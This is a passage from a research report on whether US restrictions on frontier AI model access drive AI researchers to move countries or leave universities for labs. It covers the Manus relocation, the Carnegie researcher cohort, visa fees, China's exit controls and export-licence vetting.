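These engineers had not lost access to a model, either. Silicon UK's *Microsoft Offering Relocation Out Of China For AI, Cloud Engineers* reports that when Microsoft made the offer, the US government had tightened its controls on AI chips and was considering limits on China's access to American AI models. The government had also just announced 100% tariffs on some Chinese goods. A source told Feng and Pan, in *Microsoft asks China-based AI workers to move overseas amid rising US-China tensions*, that Microsoft had already stopped hiring in China. At most, the company was preparing for a possible future loss of access. Its relocation efforts had started on a smaller scale in June 2023, when it sought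 visas to move 20 to 40 AI experts from Beijing to Vancouver.

An internal transfer is much easier than ordinary emigration because the engineer keeps her employer, who can also arrange the visa. The number who accepted would therefore be worth knowing. If most turned down even this offer, few AI engineers would be likely to move on their own because of a restriction.

### Start-ups that moved to Singapore

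Caixin's *China AI Startups Head to Singapore in Bid for Global Growth* (2024) reports that "scores" of Chinese AI firms had moved to Singapore. News reports often use "relocation" both for registering a company there and for moving its engineers, so this figure may reflect registrations more than staff moves, for which there is less evidence.

| Company | Change of address | People known to have moved | Reported attraction |
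|---|---|---|---|
| Tabcut | Hangzhou to Singapore, March 2024 | Unknown | Investors and customers |
| HeyGen | Shenzhen to Los Angeles | Unknown | US investors |
| Manus | Beijing to Singapore, mid-2025 | More than 40 technical staff, and three founders | US investors, chips and models |
| MiroMind | China to Singapore and California, by April 2026 | All its remaining staff in China, number unknown | Unknown |

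The entry for MiroMind is the least certain, since it comes from AESOP Academy's summary of a Washington Post newsletter. TMTPost's *China's Viral AI Agent Startup Manus Relocates to Singapore* includes two more companies, WIZ.AI and MainFunc, in the same trend. It describes them only as businesses based abroad whose founders used to work for Chinese technology companies, so the two companies may never have had engineers in China to move.

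### Why Manus moved

Manus is the best-documented case, and it should be a favourable one for the idea that people move to get access to models. The company makes an AI agent, software that carries out multi-step tasks such as screening job applicants. It doesn't train its own language models, and the agent used other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude and Alibaba's Qwen, according to GMT8 Press' *Manus's Singapore Shift*. Losing the American models would therefore have damaged its product directly.

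Manus's parent company, Butterfly Effect, registered a Singapore company in August 2023, but the engineers stayed in Beijing for almost two more years. Manus launched its agent in March 2025 and soon raised $75 million from investors led by Benchmark, a Californian venture capital firm. The founders moved to Singapore in May, according to The Decoder, and the engineers had followed by early July.

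Accounts differ on what share of Manus's staff moved to Singapore. TMTPost reports that more than 40 people left and about 120 remained in China, so about a quarter moved. UTS (2026) describes 40 core engineers out of a total of 120, which is a third. Manus laid off many of those who stayed and then closed the China team, so most of its Chinese staff lost their jobs without leaving the country.

TMTPost reported that investors believed Manus had to relocate to keep working with ChatGPT and Claude, and quoted an analyst who thought a Chinese headquarters made this harder. But Manus was already using Claude while its engineers were in Beijing, so it did not need to move 40 people to get access, though it may have feared losing it.

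The evidence on chips is contradictory. A source close to Manus told TMTPost that a shortage of advanced Nvidia chips had slowed the company's work, and Singaporean media reported that its head of research blamed US export restrictions. Manus denied this, saying that it doesn't develop language models and so doesn't need such chips (Malay Mail, 2025). It attributed the layoffs to operational efficiency (TechNode, 2025).

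The most convincing explanation for why Manus's founders left China is their American funding. US limits on investment in Chinese AI companies had taken effect in January 2025, and the US Treasury was reviewing Benchmark's investment in Manus. The founders left within weeks of that investment. UTS concludes that they wanted to avoid scrutiny of their American funding and eventually sell the company for billions. In December they agreed to sell it to Meta for about $2 billion. The case shows that American restrictions can move engineers, but the restriction on investment probably mattered more than any restriction on models.

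### Beijing's order to undo the sale

China's commerce ministry began reviewing Manus's sale to Meta in January 2026. In March the authorities barred two of Manus's founders from leaving the country, and on 27 April China's economic planning agency ordered the companies to undo the deal. By then Manus employees had joined Meta's AI team (Gordon, 2026, *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*).

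From the beginning of June, Meta barred those employees from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Manus became independent again, and in October it raised more than $500 million from investors including the Chinese company Tencent. It has considered a joint venture incorporated in China that could lead to a Hong Kong listing, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026).

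Manus's legal and financial ties shifted from China to the United States and part of the way back in little over a year. None of these reports mentions the engineers moving back to Beijing, although Manus plans to hire both in China and abroad, according to China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026). The company's address would have been a wrong guide to where its engineers were in 2023, and might be again if the joint venture goes ahead.

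The order may have had a larger effect on people who have not yet started a company. Gordon points out that founders who stay in China give up American funding and chips, while those who start there and leave later risk the trouble Manus had, so some may set up abroad from the start. Records of companies leaving China would not include these diverted newcomers.

Founders elsewhere in Asia are moving too. The venture capital firm Antler has helped more than 30 Asian founding teams move to the United States since 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Its head for Asia said customers, talent and capital attracted them. The United States received 80% of the world's start-up funding in the first quarter of 2026 and Asia 9.6%, so founders would have reason to move even without restrictions on models.

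### Responses to Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic's rule of September 2025 is a cleaner test because it cut Chinese-controlled firms off from only one company's models. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, runs a coding tool called Trae from Singapore, but Trae still lost access to Claude.

Trae told users in early November that it was dropping Claude. It promised them the same performance and still offered OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the Chinese models Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, according to GMT8 Press' *Byte and Tencent's AI programming tools have both removed the Claude model* (2025). Trae had an obvious reason to reassure its customers, but two of these were frontier models from American companies, so the access gap was probably small.

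Tencent's coding tool dropped Claude around the same time. Analysts expected the rule to have little effect on Chinese AI development, partly because people could still reach Claude through relay sites, which forward requests from a permitted location. The Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot AI competed for the customers Anthropic had turned away, according to KrASIA's *Anthropic’s China ban seen as low impact* (2025). The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides* reports that some large firms also kept indirect access through cloud services or overseas subsidiaries.

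All of these responses are forms of substitution or evasion, neither of which requires engineers to move. The reports do not mention any firm that moved engineers or sold itself to new owners to regain access to Claude.

In June 2026, nine months after the rule took effect, Fortune (2026) reported that Chinese technology companies were still recruiting in Singapore, offering people with AI doctorates between $150,000 and $273,000 a year. The high pay might partly make up for the loss of Claude, but these companies were competing for scarce researchers anyway. A better test of the rule's effect would be whether their engineers left for Singaporean or American employers more often after the rule than before, but the reports have no figures on that.

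### Chinese researchers in the United States from 2019 to 2025

Company cases show what managers decided, but the best evidence on individual researchers is the cohort that Sheehan and Zhuang followed for the Carnegie Endowment. From MacroPolo's sample of 675 researchers with papers at the 2019 NeurIPS conference, they selected the 100 who had taken their first degree in China and were working or studying at US institutions. In 2025 they looked up where each of the 100 worked.

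| Where the 100 were in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| US companies | 41 |
| US universities, as professors | 40 |
| US doctoral or postdoctoral positions | 6 |
| Chinese companies or universities | 10 |
| Institutions in other countries | 3 |

Losing 13 of 100 people over six years works out to about 2.3% a year. Because chance can easily shift a result based on so few people, the true share of such researchers who stayed could plausibly be between 79% and 93%.

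The ten who went to China were an unusually prominent group. Two founded companies, two took leading positions at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, had earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2023 he returned to China and started Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. A count of departures gives his move the same weight as any other, even though he helped to create a substitute that people without access to American models now use.

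These years overlap with the tightening of US controls on AI chips, which began to cover the most advanced ones in October 2022. The controls made large-scale AI research harder to do in China, which gave researchers in the United States a reason to stay. The stay rate of 87% is consistent with such an effect but doesn't establish it, because the rate was about the same before the controls existed, when about 90% of Chinese researchers who came to the United States for doctorates stayed in the long term.

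Other changes gave Chinese researchers reasons to leave. Visa renewals became slower and less certain, prosecutors charged several Chinese researchers in cases that often failed, and China's own AI industry grew. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% reported feeling racially profiled by the US government. If these pressures alone would have cut the stay rate to 75%, something else, perhaps the chip controls, kept 12 of the 100 in the country. If the rate would have been 87% anyway, the controls kept nobody. The study has no comparison group to distinguish between these possibilities, and it gives locations only for 2019 and 2025, so it doesn't show how many of the ten left before October 2022.

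The cohort also consists of people who had already gone through the difficulty of moving to America. Meanwhile, more of China's top graduates were staying at home. These young researchers had the least to give up by leaving, so if China's chip shortage was a strong reason to move to the United States, the effect should have appeared among them. Visa problems and better jobs in China may have outweighed the shortage, but in that case the shortage was not the decisive factor for them.

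### After the June 2026 restriction

People responded to the June restriction mostly with complaints and proposals. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, called it a "massive wake-up call" (Rieger, 2026, *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models*). Cohere sells models that compete with Anthropic's, so he had a commercial reason to want customers worried. Britain asked the US government for an exemption but did not get one, and some European lawmakers complained of an American "kill switch", according to DW.

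Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, proposed that EU countries explore bringing Anthropic to Europe, according to Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window*. The article does not report that anyone moved as a result.

None of these accounts documents a resignation over the restriction, a researcher hired by a lab outside the United States because of it, or a change in visa applications or doctoral choices. Much of that evidence would not exist yet. Most students starting American doctorates in autumn 2026 had accepted their places by mid-April, before the restriction. The first students who could easily take it into account are those applying this winter for autumn 2027.

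Researchers had also protested against an earlier, short-lived restriction. In late March 2026, NeurIPS stopped accepting papers from Chinese companies under US sanctions, after legal advice that accepting them might break American law. Gordon reports that Chinese organisations called for a boycott and the conference quickly reversed the decision. People who think a restriction may soon end have good reason to protest before they consider leaving.

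The 18 days were too short to detect even a large effect on departures. If the order affected 1,000 researchers who normally leave the country at 2.3% a year, the rate found in the Carnegie cohort, about one would leave in any 18-day period. Doubling the rate would raise that to about two, but even at the normal rate, three or more would leave in roughly one 18-day period in ten. Also, few people can find a job abroad, get a visa, give notice and move in under three weeks.

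The restriction could still have made researchers think they are more likely to lose access in the future. The Toronto researcher from earlier valued access to the frontier model at $10,000 a year, so losing it for 18 days cost her about $500. Suppose that before June she saw a 1% chance each year that a place rule would cut her off for the whole year, and that she now sees a 20% chance. Her expected loss rises from $100 a year to $2,000. In the earlier hypothetical group of 1,000 researchers in Canada, a benefit of $2,000 a year was enough to make about 20 move.

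Fear of a nationality rule, by contrast, might make an engineer without a green card turn down a job at an American lab. Because the June letter restricted access by both place and nationality, the direction of any change depends on which kind of rule people now expect.

The order did not obviously discourage AI firms from expanding abroad. A week after it was issued, Fortune (2026) reported that firms were still positive about opening offices in Singapore, even though the country could lose access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

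### A study that could settle the question

Testing whether a restriction moves people would require following careers from before it began until one to three years afterwards, and comparing the people it covered with similar people it didn't cover. One year allows time for job searches and visas, and three years would also include researchers who wait until they finish a doctorate or a contract. Over a period much longer than that, new substitutes and other policy changes would make the effect hard to isolate.

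For a nationality rule, the natural comparison is between foreign persons and green card holders at the same labs. They work for the same managers and see the same job offers, but only the foreign persons lose the model. The estimated effect is

(D_after − D_before) − (G_after − G_before)

where D is the share of foreign persons who leave the country each year and G is the same share for green card holders. If D rises from 3% to 6% while G rises from 1% to 2%, the estimate is two percentage points. This is only convincing if the two groups' departures moved in step before the restriction. Foreign persons would also be more exposed to any change in visa policy, so the study should include foreign persons at labs whose models stayed open to everyone.

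Much of the data needed to study this question already exists. Li and colleagues studied job changes between firms using a database that covers 58 countries, and they identified AI jobs by searching titles and descriptions for keywords. But the published version of their data is poorly suited to this question because it ends in 2022, records only the year of each job change and leaves out moves from one region to another.

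AI workers also move a lot without any restriction on access. Li and colleagues ranked American firms by how central they were to the movement of AI workers, and on average more than a quarter of the top tenth dropped out of that group each year. In their equivalent ranking for non-AI jobs, fewer than a tenth did. A researcher who saw one lab lose staff after a restriction could easily mistake this ordinary turnover for an effect of the restriction.

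A worse problem is that career records rarely include citizenship. In the invented lab described earlier, 65 researchers were born abroad, but a nationality rule barred only 20 of them. If the rule made an extra 10% of those 20 leave, that would be two people, or 3% of the 65. A study that used birthplace or first degree in place of legal status would therefore find less than a third of the true effect. Employers know their staff's legal status, so Anthropic or another lab could measure the effect far better than outsiders.

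If 2.3% of people normally leave each year, the study would need roughly 1,650 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate after one year. With three years of records before and after the restriction, it would need about 570 in each group. Carnegie's sample of 100 people was large enough to show that there was no mass return to China, but far too small to detect a doubling in the departure rate.

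The same records should also show changes of employer and research topic. Identifying newcomers who went elsewhere instead would require a separate count of job and doctoral applicants.

The June order ended too soon for such a study. Anthropic's ownership rule is a better candidate because it has lasted for more than a year. Researchers could compare AI engineers in Singapore who work for Chinese-controlled companies with those who work for other companies there, before and after September 2025. Indirect access to Claude would make any effect smaller, and the rule gives people a reason to change employer, not country. But if engineers don't change jobs within Singapore to regain access to a frontier model, it would seem unlikely that many others would emigrate for it.

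## Movement from universities to the companies that hold the models

When a company gives a model only to its own staff and chosen partners, a researcher can get access by changing jobs, without changing citizenship. She may still have to move to another country, because few companies have frontier models. Anthropic and OpenAI are based in San Francisco, and Google DeepMind is based in London but owned by a Californian company.

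In July 2026 Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, won the most prestigious award in his field. Minutes later he announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety division (Tiku, 2026, *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*). The move takes a professor from his university, but it is a loss of talent for Canada only if he leaves the country for the job.

A researcher in Europe is unlikely to gain access to a frontier model by moving between European firms. Li and colleagues ranked firms by how central they were to AI workers' job changes in 2022. The top five in Europe were Accenture, Capgemini, Airbus, Siemens and Volkswagen, none of which trains frontier models. The top five in the United States were Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple. The European ranking leaves out moves to American companies' European offices, which may be the researcher's best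 route to a frontier model.

### How many academics leave

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best long-run figures, based on the publications of 42,000 AI researchers linked to US employment records. The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. The share of academic AI researchers who left for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% over the 2010s and early 2020s. At the higher rate, a department with 30 AI researchers loses about one a year. Around 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later.

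These records end in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Most of the increase therefore came before companies had models that academics badly wanted but couldn't use, so access restrictions can't have caused it.

Current counts are much rougher. The Atlantic found at least 80 current or former professors at four leading AI companies, according to 爱范儿's *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), a Chinese technology report. That figure is a running total, not a yearly rate. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says departures have risen sharply this year, according to 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, which relays reporting by The Information. 张's article names only four professors who left in 2026, so the evidence for the increase is mostly the impressions of people who stayed behind.

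Professors are also a small share of the people moving from universities to companies. According to 爱范儿, Stanford's AI Index found that new AI PhDs split about evenly between industry and academia in 2011, but by 2022 71% went to industry and 20% to academia. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) tracked 150,000 computer science researchers worldwide. Among those with PhDs, the share working for one of six big technology companies three years after graduation rose from 5% to 11% between 2005 and 2020. American universities award about 4,000 doctorates a year in computer science and electrical engineering. If the 11% applies to them, about 440 graduates from each year would be working at those six companies three years later, more than five times the number of professors The Atlantic counted.

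These new graduates are also the most likely to respond to a restriction, and many are foreigners. Between the 2000s and the 2010s, the number of AI researchers in American industry grew by about 10,500, and people born abroad made up roughly 6,200 of that increase, based on the shares that Akcigit and colleagues report. Many presumably came to the United States as students, so they didn't cross a border when they joined a company. But they may have chosen an American university partly because it could lead to such a job. If so, an employer rule could affect migration years before anyone changes employer.

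A researcher also can't get access this way unless a company hires her, which can depend partly on a borderline conference decision. Miserocchi and colleagues studied about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper to ICLR, a leading AI conference, between 2017 and 2020. They compared researchers whose papers were accepted with similar researchers whose papers were rejected despite comparable reviews. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six companies by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the next two.

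### Pay, computing power and model access

Pay is the easiest attraction to measure. The earnings threshold for the top 1% of AI researchers in industry rose from $595,000 in 2001 to $1.94 million in 2021, while the same threshold in universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000 (all in 2015 dollars). A few offers are far higher. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years (Sanders and Schneier, 2026, *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*).

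Most people who move get nothing like that. Akcigit and colleagues found that academics who moved to industry ended up earning 63% more, relative to similar academics who moved between universities. That is about $59,000 a year on a salary of $93,000, the average for men in academia in their data. The Toronto researcher in the earlier example valued access to a frontier model at $10,000 a year, which is an invented figure. Access would have to be worth about six times that to her to match the gain from moving to industry.

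Academics themselves more often mention computing power. Gonzalez said it would be very hard to give up a company's resources and return to working with graduate students who have little equipment. Anca Dragan, also from Berkeley, said when she joined Google DeepMind that she needed its data, computing power and budget for frontier safety research. Sarah Soule, dean of Stanford's business school, also cited computing power and data, and the chance to profit when a company goes public, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026).

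The timing of moves gives these accounts some support. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Afterwards, the yearly rate at which academics under 40 left for large, long-established companies rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the rate for other companies stayed flat. Transformers improve with more data and computing power, which the large companies had. But those companies also paid well, and the records don't show how much each factor mattered.

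If Anthropic gave every professor access to its best unreleased model, they would still lack the computing power to train one like it. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Google spent $1.5 billion on DeepMind alone, as much as the US government allocated to non-defence academic AI research. Lifting a restriction on access would therefore remove only one of the reasons to leave universities, and probably not the main one.

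People who study frontier models may move to the companies that hold them to get access. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, an essay for people considering jobs at AI companies, lists direct access to frontier models among the benefits. One use it gives for this access is testing whether a model has particular dangerous capabilities and whether the safeguards against them work.

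Access may also be growing more valuable to everyone else. According to *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Chandar and Frazier, 2026), OpenAI's figures suggest that AI agents do the equivalent of another 3.1 days of work for each day its median researcher works. The access gap is smaller than 3.1 days because outsiders have agents too. If public models did the equivalent of 2.5 days, an outsider would get 3.5 days' work done in the time an insider did 4.1, about 15% less.

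### What universities lose

Researchers who join companies publish much less. Akcigit and colleagues found that these researchers wrote 65% fewer papers a year than similar people who moved between universities, and obtained more than six times as many patents as before. Miserocchi and colleagues compared people who joined the six big companies with people who took tenure-track jobs, and found a 57% drop in publications after five years. They estimate that about 1,050 AI papers a year are never made public as a result, which is less than a fifth of the number of papers at NeurIPS in 2025.

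The estimate is uncertain because researchers who later joined companies were publishing at an increasing rate before they left universities. The true loss is smaller if they were publishing more to attract job offers and might have slowed down anyway, and larger if their publication rate would have kept rising. Publishing fewer papers also doesn't necessarily mean they did less research, because companies keep many results private.

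The NeurIPS counts leave out people who don't publish, so they can also miss moves between countries. If a researcher leaves Toronto for San Francisco and stops publishing, she drops out of Canada's total without being added to the American one.

When professors leave for companies, their departments lose teaching and supervision as well as papers. Gofman and Jin, cited by Miserocchi and colleagues, found that students started fewer companies after technology firms hired away their AI professors. Before ChatGPT, leading labs often let established academics keep a part-time university post and continue training students, according to Fortune (2025).

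Some professors now join AI companies while officially on leave from their universities. Gonzalez described an ideal cycle in which academics spend time in industry and then bring what they learned back to their students, but he expects most of his colleagues who are on leave at AI companies to stay there. The philosopher Ben Levinstein went on leave from the University of Illinois to work at Anthropic, then decided to resign from the university and stay at the company, according to Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026). Counting only resignations therefore dates some departures a year or two late.

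The departures could also make access restrictions more harmful to the people who remain, because they fall back on open-weight models, which academics help to build. Before Sanmi Koyejo left Stanford for Meta in July, one of his doctoral students developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model. Jennifer Chayes, who heads Berkeley's computing college, worries that such departures weaken the West's ability to compete in open models. The Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two* makes a similar point about open-source software, noting that the Berkeley labs behind Spark and Ray, two widely used data-processing tools, worked on five-year horizons. However, the best open-weight models currently come from Chinese companies, which don't depend on American professors staying at universities.

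### The Fable 5 dispute

The June 2026 dispute over limits on using Fable 5 to build language models is a small test of whether researchers change employer to escape a restriction. Critics such as Jeremy Howard objected that Anthropic's own staff could still use its best model for this work. If so, the limits gave researchers a new reason to apply to Anthropic.

Several prominent researchers did change jobs that month. Fortune (2026) reported that Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the transformer paper, left Google, and that days later John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Keenable's *Meta drained OpenAI in 2025*, an unofficial list of moves between labs, lists Shazeer as moving to OpenAI and two of Jumper's colleagues as joining him at Anthropic.

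The limits are a poor explanation for these moves, although the timing is suggestive. All four already worked for a company with frontier models of its own. Jumper may also have left because Google had moved him from science to a team working on AI coding. Two of the professors who left universities in July, Koyejo and Bo Li of Illinois, went to Meta, where they would be no better able to use Fable 5 without limits. A third, Maissam Barkeshli, went to Anthropic, but senior hires usually take months to arrange, so his talks may well have started before the model came out.

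Nobody appears to have changed employer because of the limits. That isn't surprising, because objectors could more easily use a rival's model for the affected work or complain, which got a partial result within a day. The limits most affected people who build language models, many of whom already work for Anthropic's competitors. A better test would be a restriction that lasted for years and covered all the leading companies' models, as might happen if they kept their best models for internal use.

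### The case for staying outside

Some academics turn these jobs down. Chandar and Frazier, who work at Stanford and the University of Texas, argue that as AI companies draw away professors and students, society risks losing the expertise to govern what those companies build. They call the companies' growing concentration of knowledge the "Silicon Tower". They accept that insiders have models months ahead of the public ones, but see this as part of the problem, because if only employees understand the most advanced AI, everyone else has to rely on what the companies choose to tell them.

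Since May, Google and Anthropic have hired three leading economists from Stanford, Chicago and Virginia who study AI's effect on jobs. Tiku reports that observers worry company backing can distort how researchers approach their work. An economist at a company may have better data on how people use its models but may find it harder to publish a result that embarrasses her employer.

Staying at a university limits some researchers much more than others. An economist or a lawyer can do most of her work without access to an unreleased model. A researcher who wants to test whether that model would deceive its users needs the company to admit her as an outside evaluator. Researchers who do such tests therefore have the weakest reason to stay, although their independence would be the most valuable.

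Sanders and Schneier also think academia is losing out, but in *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*, a version of their essay on Schneier's website, they advise universities not to compete on pay. They would rather have a broad range of institutions where researchers can do well at every level than a few rich ones bidding for star researchers. That might keep people who care about public research, but it would do little to keep those who leave for more computing power.

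### Offices abroad

Companies can also give researchers access by opening offices where the researchers live. Google DeepMind is based in London and has long had research teams in Canada and France. OpenAI and Anthropic have both opened offices in London, Dublin, Zurich and Tokyo, among other cities. But an office that mainly sells software to local businesses may have no jobs for people who train or study models.

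Suppose 100 researchers at Canadian universities join AI companies to get access to their models. If 60 take jobs in California and 40 work at offices in Canada, Canadian universities lose 100 researchers but Canada loses only 60. The location of a company's offices can also change which country a researcher moves to. A researcher from Chennai who can't get an American visa might join a London office and have much the same access there.

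However, a foreign office can lose its best researchers all at once, and governments can cut off its access to models. Three researchers left OpenAI's Zurich office together when Meta hired them in June 2025, according to Keenable. The June order covered a British engineer in Anthropic's London office on two grounds, her location and her nationality. Two weeks later the Commerce Department let the company's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again, but her access still depended on a decision in Washington, even though she worked for an American company.

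## Visas, exit bans and other limits on moving

The country a researcher wants to move to can refuse her a visa, and the country she lives in can stop her from leaving. Even after she moves, export law may deny her access to the model she came for.

These limits compound. Suppose 100 researchers want to join a lab abroad to work on a restricted model. If 60 can get visas, 90% of those are free to leave home, and 70% of those are then allowed to work on the model, only about 38 can do so. A low number of moves can therefore reflect these limits as much as a lack of interest.

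### Entering the United States

The H-1B is the main American work visa for foreign professionals. Companies compete for 85,000 new visas a year. Universities and some research organisations are exempt from this cap.

In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B petitions (White House, *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*, 2025). Employers typically paid $2,000 to $5,000 before then (Raymond, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, 2026). The payment applies mainly to people hired from abroad, and generally not to students already in the country or to renewals. The government can waive it in the national interest, but the immigration agency said waivers would be "extraordinarily rare" (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, *President Trump and USCIS announce $100,000 H-1B fee*).

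Courts have disagreed about whether the fee is legal. A federal judge in Washington upheld it in December 2025, citing the president's broad power over entry. In June 2026 a judge in Massachusetts struck it down as a tax that Congress had not authorised, and in July an appeals court refused to put that ruling on hold. Trump extended the fee anyway on 18 September, in the White House's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (2026). It runs to 21 September 2027, but the government's appeal is unresolved and enforcement is uncertain, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026).

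The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) also proposes a permanent fee on different legal grounds, and the two fees would affect different people.

| | Fee of 2025, extended in 2026 | Fee proposed in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | $100,000 | $103,265 |
| A US company hires someone from Toronto | Company pays | Company pays |
| A US company hires a foreign graduate of a US university | Generally exempt | Company pays |
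| A US university hires someone from Toronto | University pays | Exempt |

The proposed H-1B fee would do more to keep foreigners out of AI companies, because many come to America as students and join a company later. The government expects the fee to raise about $8.8 billion a year from 85,000 petitions, according to Xinhua's *U.S. Homeland Security proposes H-1B fee* (2026). That estimate assumes employers would pay the full fee for every new worker under the cap.

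A leading AI company could easily afford the existing $100,000 visa fee. Over a six-year visa, it comes to less than $17,000 a year, for people who may earn many times that. The fee is a much bigger obstacle for universities, because it exceeds the average annual salary of about $93,000 for the male academics in Akcigit and colleagues' data. Few employers have paid it. Some technology companies are instead moving jobs to workers abroad by expanding in India and elsewhere.

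Well-known researchers can also apply for the O-1 visa, which is for people with "extraordinary ability". It has no annual cap, and neither fee applies to it. New graduates will often find it harder to qualify.

Other changes affect people early in their careers. The government has replaced the random H-1B lottery with one weighted by wages, starting with visas for the 2027 fiscal year, according to Greenberg Traurig's *H-1B Program Update*. When the rule was still a proposal, Kraus pointed out that a well-paid event planner could outrank an early-career AI engineer, because the weighting compares wages within each occupation. Since January 2026, public universities in Texas have needed written permission from a state agency to sponsor any H-1B worker.

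The administration also proposed limiting student visas to four years, less than most doctorates take, with extensions only on application. In a survey of international students who planned to finish a PhD and stay in the country, 18% said they would definitely not have come under such a rule, and another 31% said they probably wouldn't have. These are stated intentions, so the real effect could be much smaller. Kraus notes that some observers expected a large fall in foreign enrolment in 2025, but early government data suggested a smaller one.

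Green cards also matter because nationality rules like the June 2026 one don't cover people who hold them. Under the Gold Card programme, as Kraus described it, an applicant pays $1 million plus a $15,000 processing fee for faster approval. Even then, Indian and Chinese citizens may wait years because the United States limits how many green cards it issues to people from each country. In August 2026 the State Department postponed immigrant visa interviews at embassies and consulates worldwide, according to Xinhua's *U.S. State Department pauses immigrant visa applications worldwide* (2026). Engineers applying from inside the United States don't need these interviews, so the postponement would affect only those applying from abroad, such as from Chennai.

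### Talent visas in other countries

Researchers who can't enter the United States have several alternatives. Britain's Global Talent visa doesn't require a job offer, though an approved body usually has to endorse the applicant. Under Canada's Global Talent Stream, the employer applies first, and the government aims to process work permits in about two weeks. Most EU countries issue the Blue Card, which requires a job offer and a minimum salary, and some also have their own visas for researchers. China's new K visa lets young science and technology graduates enter without a job offer or a sponsor.

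Visa statistics rarely identify AI researchers, so the number of visas issued under these schemes would not show how many of them each country attracted.

A visa also doesn't come with research funding. Kraus reports that Britain set up a £54 million Global Talent Fund to recruit leading researchers. That is less than a third of what Meta reportedly offered a single AI researcher. The fund might be enough to attract a professor choosing between two universities, but it can't compete with the companies that have frontier models.

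### Leaving China

On 26 May 2026 Bloomberg reported that Beijing was restricting travel by AI founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. China had long used such controls on sensitive researchers and on executives of state-owned companies.

The evidence for the new restrictions is limited. The institute's article relays one news report and doesn't give the number of people affected or explain whether they need permission for each trip or can't leave at all. The exit ban on two of Manus's founders is better documented, but it came during a review of one sale.

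China's new outbound investment rules are better documented, because the government published them on 1 June and they took effect a month later. In the translation the institute quotes, they restrict "dispatching technical personnel across borders" in connection with exports that China prohibits. The same restriction covers organising people to work abroad and providing technical guidance or training across borders.

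This wording seems aimed at organisations that send people abroad. It doesn't clearly cover an engineer who resigns and finds her own job in Singapore. It might cover a company that wanted to transfer 40 engineers there, as Manus did in 2025, if the company's technology is on China's prohibited list.

If fewer AI engineers leave China in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether they preferred to stay or were prevented from leaving. Exit restrictions could also discourage some Chinese researchers abroad from going home. A researcher in Pittsburgh might take a three-year job in Beijing, but not if she thinks she may never be able to leave. China could then keep more of the researchers it has but attract fewer from abroad.

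Western countries ordinarily let AI researchers at private companies leave for better jobs, and the institute's article argues against copying China. But it suggests that where the public pays to train important researchers, governments could ask for cooling-off periods, repayment or reports on later employment. Even these milder conditions might discourage a researcher who expects to move again.

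### Permission to work on the model

Even after a researcher gets an American visa, her employer may need an export licence to show her controlled technology. In an H-1B petition, the employer must certify either that it needs no such licence or that it will get one before releasing the technology to her (Upadhyay, 2026, *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk*). Civil fines under the Commerce Department's rules can exceed $374,000 per violation, and wilful violations can lead to 20 years in prison.

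Just Security argues that some of a model's answers can count as controlled technology even when the model itself isn't controlled. For example, a researcher who tests whether an unreleased model would help someone build a chemical weapon could receive controlled information.

Defence contractors and chipmakers have long handled such problems with technology control plans, which are written procedures for who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. The plans cover security, staff screening, training and internal checks. Just Security recommends that AI labs adopt these plans and adapt them to log users' prompts and the model's outputs. Other industries record who opened which file, but a model can produce controlled information that was never stored in one.

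The amount of vetting would depend on the job. For most employees, a lab would check only their immigration status and whether they appear on government lists. For employees who query unreleased models or run tests involving weapons or hacking, it would also review travel, contacts and business ties in certain countries. The few who could copy a model's parameters or disable its safeguards would fill in a detailed questionnaire and face continuous vetting, much like people with security clearances.

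Some jobs would still require a deemed-export licence. The Commerce Department lets companies release certain controlled technology to citizens of partner countries without one, but no comparable exception covers Chinese citizens. The company has to apply separately for each person and keep that person away from the controlled work while it waits. For military technology, the policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals. According to Just Security, labs may have to exclude them from some weapons-related tests, though not from using models in general.

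### Whether vetting can replace exclusion

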